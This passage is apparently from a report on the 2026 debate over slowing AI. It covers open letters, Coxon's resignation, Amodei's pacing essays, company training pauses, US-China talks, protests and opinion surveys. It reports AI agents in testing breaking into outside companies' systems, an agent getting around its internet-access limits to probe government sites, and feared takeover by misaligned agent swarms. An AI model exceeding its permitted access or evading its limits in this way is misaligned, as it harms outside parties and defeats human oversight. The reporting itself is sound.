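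In March 2026 another coalition issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute was again involved, and the supporters came from both American parties. The declaration repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, and asks for an off switch on powerful systems, which MIRI had been requesting since 2024. It also makes demands about children, jobs, personal liberty and the power of large companies. These additional demands give many more people a reason to sign, including some who think extinction is far-fetched. But they also mean a government could satisfy much of the coalition with laws on chatbots for children and on corporate liability, while companies went on training larger models. MIRI had chosen blunt messages in 2024 to avoid that kind of compromise.

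## July to December 2026: how AI incidents moved the camps

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of outside companies. Until then, most people asking for slower development had been campaigners and researchers at nonprofits. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all endorsed a slower pace, although none wanted the halt that MIRI was proposing.

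### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

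Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists the best-known of the 1,224 signatories, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Andrew Trask compared the names with staff totals on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those totals include salespeople and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

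The signatories disagreed about what to do with the tools once they had them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought governments might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised accelerationist followers to fight any pause that risked becoming permanent. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before joining OpenAI, did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

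Their request is close to the "off switch" that MIRI had wanted governments to build since 2024. People can want an off switch whether they expect to need it next year or doubt that anyone ever will. The letter therefore supports the suggestion that MIRI would find more allies for this smaller request than for a halt.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still thought the signatories had softened the truth. He went through the statement clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024. In response to its opening sentence, which says that a dramatically better future is not guaranteed, Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. Officials would close a bridge at once, he said, if engineers disagreed that way about it. He also asked what security measures and oversight could do once AI systems were improving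 themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He was probably right, since at least one signatory had said publicly that he opposed stopping. Soares's complaint is more convincing when applied to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's misbehaving agents to human extinction. A government could fund better computer security and claim to have addressed emerging risks without ever building the means to slow AI development.

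### Coxon's resignation

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. He wrote in his announcement on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. The post had more than 170 million views within about a week.

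Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's conditional pauses in 2023 and now leads its alignment science, confirmed that the company thinks AI could cause extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He considered the risk from current models low but, like Coxon, worried about companies handing AI development over to AI systems. Pachocki had also described concerns about losing control, but said OpenAI was pursuing self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier of research.

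Coxon thought some developers had not taken the danger to heart, while others felt locked in a race with people they considered less responsible. He appealed to researchers as individuals, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026).

An employee who says "it's happening anyway" is making the race argument on a small scale: somebody else will do my job, so my leaving changes nothing. That is nearly right about the work itself, since Anthropic has thousands of employees and could replace Coxon, but it underestimated his influence, because his resignation made extinction a subject for television news. Other researchers who resign can't count on the same audience. William Saunders left OpenAI over similar fears and told a Senate committee so in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in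 February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, but neither attracted anything like as much attention.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post observed that open letters from staff work when they put collective pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him. But managers also signed the July letter, which was addressed to the government, and the reader doubted that it would work. He or she compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on what governments did with them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because officials can cite them when they want to act.

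### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly, but that progress would still seem fast.

Amodei asked for pacing, which is milder than a pause or a halt. Companies that pace themselves keep training more capable systems, but more slowly than they could. A pause would stop that training temporarily, and a halt would stop it indefinitely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he said pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress.

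| | Employees' letter | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Build the means to slow AI | Call for different conditions at the laboratories | Improve models more slowly |
| Addressed to | The American government | Researchers at AI companies | AI companies and governments |
| When to slow down | If it becomes necessary | Not specified in his appeal to researchers | Now |
| What the writer gave up | Nothing | His job | Some privacy, by letting outside evaluators into Anthropic |

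Amodei set out three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, examine models during and after training, and check that the company follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

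Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That step does not slow anything by itself, but it would help rivals trust each other enough to take the second. The second step is harder because competition law may forbid companies to agree on how fast they improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government support, and he considered the third step harder still. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* says he briefly raised the idea of a global pause and called agreement on one "unlikely".

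### How slow is slow enough?

Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

Those two claims imply a much sharper slowdown than "pacing" suggests. If a dangerous level of ability is t months away at the present speed, and companies want e extra months, they have to cut their speed to this fraction of what it is now:

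t / (t + e)

If companies treat Amodei's internet takeover as the dangerous level, the fractions are:

| Time left at present speed | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | one third | one fifth |
| 12 months | one half | one third |

Companies would have to slow their progress by between half and four-fifths. If AI is also speeding up AI research, as Amodei says, progress without an agreement would accelerate, and they would have to slow it by more. He might reply that the critical level is further away than the internet takeover. But on his shorter forecast, pacing differs little from a pause. A company that worked at a fifth of its normal speed for thirty months would make as much progress as one that worked normally for six months and then paused for two years.

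Unlike a pause, pacing would give researchers a steady supply of slightly better systems to study, which matters to anyone who agrees with Christiano that developers learn as AI systems become more capable. A pause is easier to verify, because an inspector can see whether a training run is taking place but would struggle to measure whether progress has slowed by two-thirds.

### From "untenable" to "we must"

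In January, Amodei called stopping AI untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes another line from that essay, describing humanity's coming rite of passage as "both turbulent and inevitable". He did not withdraw either claim in September, and did not need to, because he was still not asking anyone to stop. In January he had allowed for a modest slowdown by the democracies if export controls gave them a lead over China, but in September he called a slowdown necessary.

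Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because companies were using it to build its successors, and agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. These are reasons to think AI is more dangerous, but they don't make an agreement with China more likely, and he did not claim that they did.

The formula for a campaign's value helps explain how he could change his mind about policy without becoming more hopeful about politics. With the same invented numbers as before (a 10% risk after a halt, and 2 points added by a failed campaign), a campaign at a p(doom) of 20% is worth running if its chance of success is above 17%. At a p(doom) of 50%, the threshold falls to about 5%. Someone whose p(doom) rises like this can start to support a slowdown they still think is unlikely.

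Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November with proposed principles for legislation. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and says the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. This is a good answer to people who quote a p(doom) as if nobody could change it, but the argument applies more widely than he takes it. He says that when many groups can build powerful AI, *how* they build it matters enormously. MIRI would answer that the number of groups able to build it also depends on choices, including who may buy chips.

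### What the companies paused

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused its own training, which it had not done after the 2023 letter. Altman said the break-in had forced the pause and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, whom Axios had known as a leading advocate of acceleration, also said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt to each new level of ability.

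OpenAI detailed its August pauses in a September post, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of them concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
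| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August, when it restarted |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and training in riskier simulated environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Announced in late September, with no date for resuming |

OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models after an agent in training got around its limits on internet access. The Associated Press reported in September, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

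This was a pause by the usual definition, because it was temporary and had a condition for ending. Unlike PauseAI's proposal, it bound only OpenAI, which would itself judge when the condition was met. At two weeks, the August stoppages were also much shorter than the six months the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

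The pauses do weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop anything. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work while competing closely with Anthropic. But neither company stopped long enough to show what a rival would do with a six-month lead, which is the case that worries Karnofsky and Amodei.

The incidents also bear on a problem Anthropic had with its old safety thresholds, which was that its staff could not tell whether a model had crossed them. A break-in at another company is much harder to explain away than an ambiguous test result, and it got executives to act within weeks. But this kind of warning comes only after something has gone wrong, so it is useful only while the failures are small enough to survive. Here too, the argument depends on whether danger grows gradually.

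### Washington and Beijing

Trump at first seemed to be moving in the same direction. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported in July that he had raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. By mid-September he had changed course. On Truth Social he called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason for refusing a slowdown: "whoever wins AI wins".

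On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord instead. The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The president said they would "self-police", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The outside auditors resemble Amodei's first step, which the companies had already offered to take, but the accord does not limit the rate of progress.

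Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports that China called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei wanted democracies to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that their lead would be as large as possible, and then ask China to cooperate. A government has little reason to accept an agreement designed to keep it in second place. China's rejection therefore doesn't show that it would refuse a treaty on equal terms, like the one MIRI had drafted.

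In a memo it updated on 13 October, MIRI collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, and concluded that China had consistently signalled since 2017 that it was willing to take part in governing AI worldwide. The statements are evidence against the assumption that China would never negotiate. But a government loses nothing by expressing willingness, and the statements don't show whether China would admit inspectors to its data centres.

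After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Reuters and other agencies reported. This was more than Understanding AI had led its readers to expect a week or so earlier, when both sides seemed far from any deal, but much less than a slowdown. Scher and colleagues at MIRI had proposed joint declarations and exchanges of information as the first stage of a gradual route to their treaty. The talks were consistent with that route, but equally consistent with two rivals wanting to avoid accidents while they raced.

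The Center for AI Safety gave a reason why America might risk less by slowing down than Trump supposed. Chinese companies often match American models through distillation, which means training a system on another system's answers. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. They might still catch up, but to get ahead they would have to do the original research themselves. This weakens the argument that America must hurry to avoid being overtaken, unless Chinese laboratories can lead when they have to.

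### MIRI after its warnings became news

After years of expecting to be ignored, MIRI announced in an autumn statement, *Meeting the moment*, that the global conversation on AI had begun. It credited Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the series of incidents with AI agents. In a second statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Aaron Scher wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. MIRI also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

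MIRI could keep its position because other people were moving towards it. Its leaders had bet in 2024 that candour would work better than diplomacy, and the events of the autumn only partly support them. Coxon's blunt warning reached far more people than the signatories' careful letter had. But the chief executives who responded to the alarm asked for pacing, and the president signed an accord that did not require even that.

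MIRI's estimate of what governments will do has also held up so far. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their treaty did not exist. By the end of September many more people were frightened, but the two governments whose consent the treaty needs had both rejected a far milder plan.

### How much PauseAI grew

Most of the figures on the protest movement come from one Guardian report from October 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reprints that report, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article, credits the Guardian for the same numbers, so neither article independently confirms them.

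According to the Guardian, PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. After the July break-in, about 100 people a week were signing up as volunteers, twice as many as before. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 did, about fourteen times the rate before the break-in. These counts must have come from PauseAI itself, and they don't show how much time the new volunteers gave. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, did say that many existing volunteers had decided to give the cause much more of their time. He had published a LessWrong post headed "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", and he told the Guardian he now had hope that "we could actually survive this situation".

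PauseAI's marches are harder to count. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February, in a protest it organised with Pull the Plug and other groups. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also estimated 300 at the peak, and gave Pull the Plug's own figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that she had marched with "thousands". The organisers had an incentive to report a large crowd, so their figure of 300 is much more credible. That is still far more than the few dozen people who attended a PauseAI protest in London the previous summer.

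In November PauseAI UK marched through London again, but the autumn's alarm had not produced a mass movement on the streets. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the crowd at "hundreds". Even if that meant 900, the crowd had only tripled since February, while weekly sign-ups had at one point risen nearly fourteenfold. Other groups had helped to fill the February march, so the comparison slightly understates PauseAI's growth.

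People also joined for different reasons. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets near Brixton underground station and called it the easiest leafleting the group had ever done. The people who stopped were worried about pupils losing the ability to think and about careless AI work in their offices. Those who mentioned AI killing everyone were mostly young. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, a century-old rural charity grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000. Its members want to protect the countryside, and many might be satisfied if a company built its data centre elsewhere.

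### Pull the Plug and direct action

Pull the Plug has gone further than PauseAI in its methods, and its demands are different. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. The group calls itself non-violent and says it is not against AI. It wants the British government to hold citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

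This demand is about who decides, so an assembly could vote to carry on. Its decisions would bind only Britain, while most of the leading companies are American. Pull the Plug can reply that a country that had consulted its citizens would have more authority to ask for an international agreement, and that some such procedure is needed to apply the condition of public support in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

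The group has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40. In September one of them climbed onto a chair at a crowded AI conference to denounce the speakers, and a video of her speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Later that autumn four others went to a technology industry dinner at a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was speaking. Two unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" until staff wrestled them out, while a 28-year-old bartender called Emma filmed. Emma told the Guardian that it was easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late", and that she wanted to show people they were not powerless.

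Fournes called such tactics "extremely counterproductive". He expected society to react against them, and the companies to use them to portray the whole movement as criminal. Some evidence supports him, since members of Pull the Plug had come from climate groups whose road blockades annoyed the public. But interrupting a dinner inconveniences bystanders much less than blocking a road. The video of the conference speech also reached far more people than any PauseAI march, though it is unclear whether any viewers came to favour a pause.

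Other protesters have taken greater risks. In August Wynd Kaufmyn, probably the first person jailed for direct action against AI, went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In late November Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in the same city. He was on his tenth day on 2 December, when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

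That gap is not necessarily a sign of insincerity. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that extreme schemes work less often than their planners believe, and that they destroy trust that might be needed later. Violence is the clearest example of such a scheme. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in April 2026, and in September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. PauseAI and Pull the Plug both reject violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, thought more people might turn to violence if governments ignored demands for accountability. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited supporters to march from the BBC's London headquarters on 5 December.

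### The charge that insiders manufactured the alarm

Accelerationists' opponents now included Altman, and some accelerationists concluded that the alarm was staged. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that AI boosters saw Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in strict worldwide rules that would favour the biggest companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more moderate, admiring Coxon's courage but questioning his forecasts and calling predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research itself was unlikely to slow. His suggestion that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public would not address systems that escape during testing.

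The boosters can point to real connections. Researchers at AI safety nonprofits quickly spread Coxon's statements, and some of those nonprofits' funders have links to effective altruism. A little under half of the people who signed the July letter were Anthropic employees. Amodei published his essay within days of the resignation, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Pull the Plug's organisers say their main backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry.

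Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He was surprised by the response, and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Outsiders can't verify that he decided alone, but Hubinger's confirmation supports his claim about what researchers discuss. The same nonprofits existed when Saunders and Sharma resigned, and could not make either of them famous, so something else must have changed. Coxon's explanation is that people had seen the cyberattacks. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, adds that "fear sells". Both explanations can be true, and neither requires a coordinated plan.

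A more serious objection concerns Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. If everyone slowed down together, the company in front would probably stay there. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, and Altman backed him although OpenAI had less to gain from the companies keeping their current positions. But Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace. Amodei accepts some of this, since he wants legislation and describes voluntary agreements as something to do while legislators work. The White House accord has so far left the companies regulating themselves, as Karpf warned.

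Anthropic has also told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". The warning seems unlikely to help sell shares, but it is also weak evidence of what the company believes, because American law requires firms to disclose risks before selling shares to the public, and their lawyers have reason to list even remote ones.

The boosters' theory fits Pull the Plug worst of all. A backer who wanted rules that suit the biggest AI companies would be unlikely to pay people to disrupt those companies' dinners and demand that citizens' assemblies overrule them. But while the backer remains anonymous, nobody outside the group can check what he or she wants, and a group that campaigns against secretive control of AI is badly placed to ask for trust about its own backer's motives.

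## What surveys show about who holds these views

Most AI researchers and most members of the public have never resigned, protested or signed an open letter over AI, and surveys suggest that their opinions do not divide the way the camps do.

### Two clusters among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of the danger differ. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

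Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

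These clusters are loose. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For example, the correlation between thinking AGI too distant to worry about and thinking the risks overstated was 0.33. If those had been yes-or-no questions that each split the experts evenly, about a third of the experts would have agreed with one statement but not the other. Some experts also agreed with statements from both clusters. Since 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have said both, which is consistent because people can exaggerate a real danger.

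Field also asked when we should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Among respondents, 23% wanted it built as fast as possible, as effective accelerationists do, and 7% wanted it never built. The other 70% chose "soon" or "eventually, but not soon".

### Whether knowledge makes people worry

The least worried experts in Field's survey also knew the least about AI safety. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that people may doubt the danger more because they haven't come across the research than because they reject its premises.

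The link does not show that learning about safety concepts makes experts worry. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. Field's way of recruiting people could also produce a link by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 ordinary experts answer a survey and 20 of them know a certain safety concept. Knowing it has no effect on worry, so 40% of each group are worried, which is 8 of the 20 who know it and 32 of the 80 who don't. If the surveyor then adds ten safety researchers, who all know the concept and are all worried, 18 of the 30 people who know it are worried, or 60%, compared with 40% of the rest.

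Field's figures also include a link in the other direction. The better people knew Markov random fields, a fairly advanced machine learning topic, the more they tended to think AGI was too far off to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Someone could argue from this that people worry because they don't know enough machine learning, and that argument would be as strong as Field's. His correlations for safety concepts are no stronger than about 0.3, and knowing those concepts had almost no relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

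Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned people to read one of four texts: a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed people's opinions much. This result does not support Field's explanation, but it does not refute it either, because only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

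### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who argued in 2022 for slowing AI, has led it each time, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

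One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubled median may overstate the rise in concern, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, only 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few of them had answered 5%.

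AI Impacts also asked what worldwide speed of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The share who wanted progress to be *much* slower rose from 5% to 9%.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more but did not want AI slowed down. They may think that slowing down would not make AI safer, or that the benefits justify the risk. Many researchers also worry more about other things. Of those surveyed, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer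 in their own words.

### How much non-response matters

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer, and they may think differently from those who did. The response rate had fallen from 15% in 2023. To gauge the possible bias, a commenter on an AI Impacts post supposed that worried researchers are three times as likely to answer as others. If "worried" means giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the 51% in the latest survey would mean about 26% of all the researchers invited. If worried researchers were a third as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 76%. So the survey can't show whether most researchers see at least a 10% risk, but even with the first bias about a quarter do. A remedy suggested in the same discussion is to invite 4,000 researchers at random and pay each of them about $100 to reply.

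Self-selection can make a very large difference to survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40 and 60% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, which they answered before the event began. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, whereas AI Impacts emailed people because they had published papers.

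The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of those companies, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

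The trade publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced AI slowed down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. Both figures are higher than the 34% who wanted slower progress in 2024, but the difference may not reflect a real rise, because Cybernews asked a different question and its small sample gives a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

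### Disagreement among safety researchers

People who work on AI safety also disagree about more than the size of the risk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. All 17 took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions.

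They also disagreed about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, a question central to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Four thought it likely that AI would improve extremely fast once it could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that society could go from nearly normal to superhuman AI running out of control in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

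When asked about the safety movement's mistakes, some interviewees said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Tegmark would put these criticisms on opposite sides of his divide, although both came from people trying to prevent the same disaster.

Seventeen people are too few to show how common each view is, and not everybody discussed every question. The interviewer also approached MIRI, which many of the interviewees criticised, but nobody there was available. The disagreement would probably have looked wider if MIRI's staff had been included.

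### What Americans say about speed

The table below compares eight polls of Americans. Two were sponsored by groups that wanted AI slowed, the AI Policy Institute (reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 2023) and the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers the Axios Harris poll, and Fox News commissioned its own. The early 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The autumn figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

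| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Choice or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | Get AI right even if slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance fast |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
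| December 2025 | Fox News | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace |
| May 2026 | YouGov for *The Economist* | AI is moving too fast | 71% agree |
| September 2026 | Public First for POLITICO | Pause AI development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
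| October 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

(Public First is a London research firm, not the American political network of the same name.)

The summer of 2026 seems to have changed these opinions very little. Pew found 63% saying "too fast" in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The comparison is rough, because 16% told Pew they were not sure, and some of them might have said "too fast" if pressed. The public's wish for slower AI was already strong in 2023, so the July break-in and Coxon's resignation evidently didn't create it. They may have made people care about it more, as the rise in PauseAI's volunteers suggests.

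Support for a pause appeared lower in September 2026 than in October 2025, probably because the questions were worded differently. The Future of Life Institute's question gave the pause an attractive purpose, proving that AI is safe. POLITICO's poll offered continuing development as an alternative, and many people said they didn't know. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which YouGov conducted in the same week as POLITICO's, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, a view closer to Amodei's pacing than to MIRI's halt.

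The two questions in the table that mention a downside of slowing down, from Axios Harris and Fox News, got the largest majorities for caution, even though mentioning a downside should make caution less popular. One reason is that neither result includes a middle answer like AP-NORC's "about right", which 27% chose. Another is that the wording made the cautious side sound better. Few people will choose errors over getting something right, and the head of any AI company could say he favoured careful development. The 77% and 80% are therefore weak evidence of how many people would give up new medicines, or let China lead, for a pause.

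Other pollsters have tested the race argument more directly. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports on a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which a majority of voters rejected all five wordings of the idea that it is better for America to have superintelligence than for China to have it. In the same poll, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in a March 2025 poll wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, but a majority also wanted America to keep its lead.

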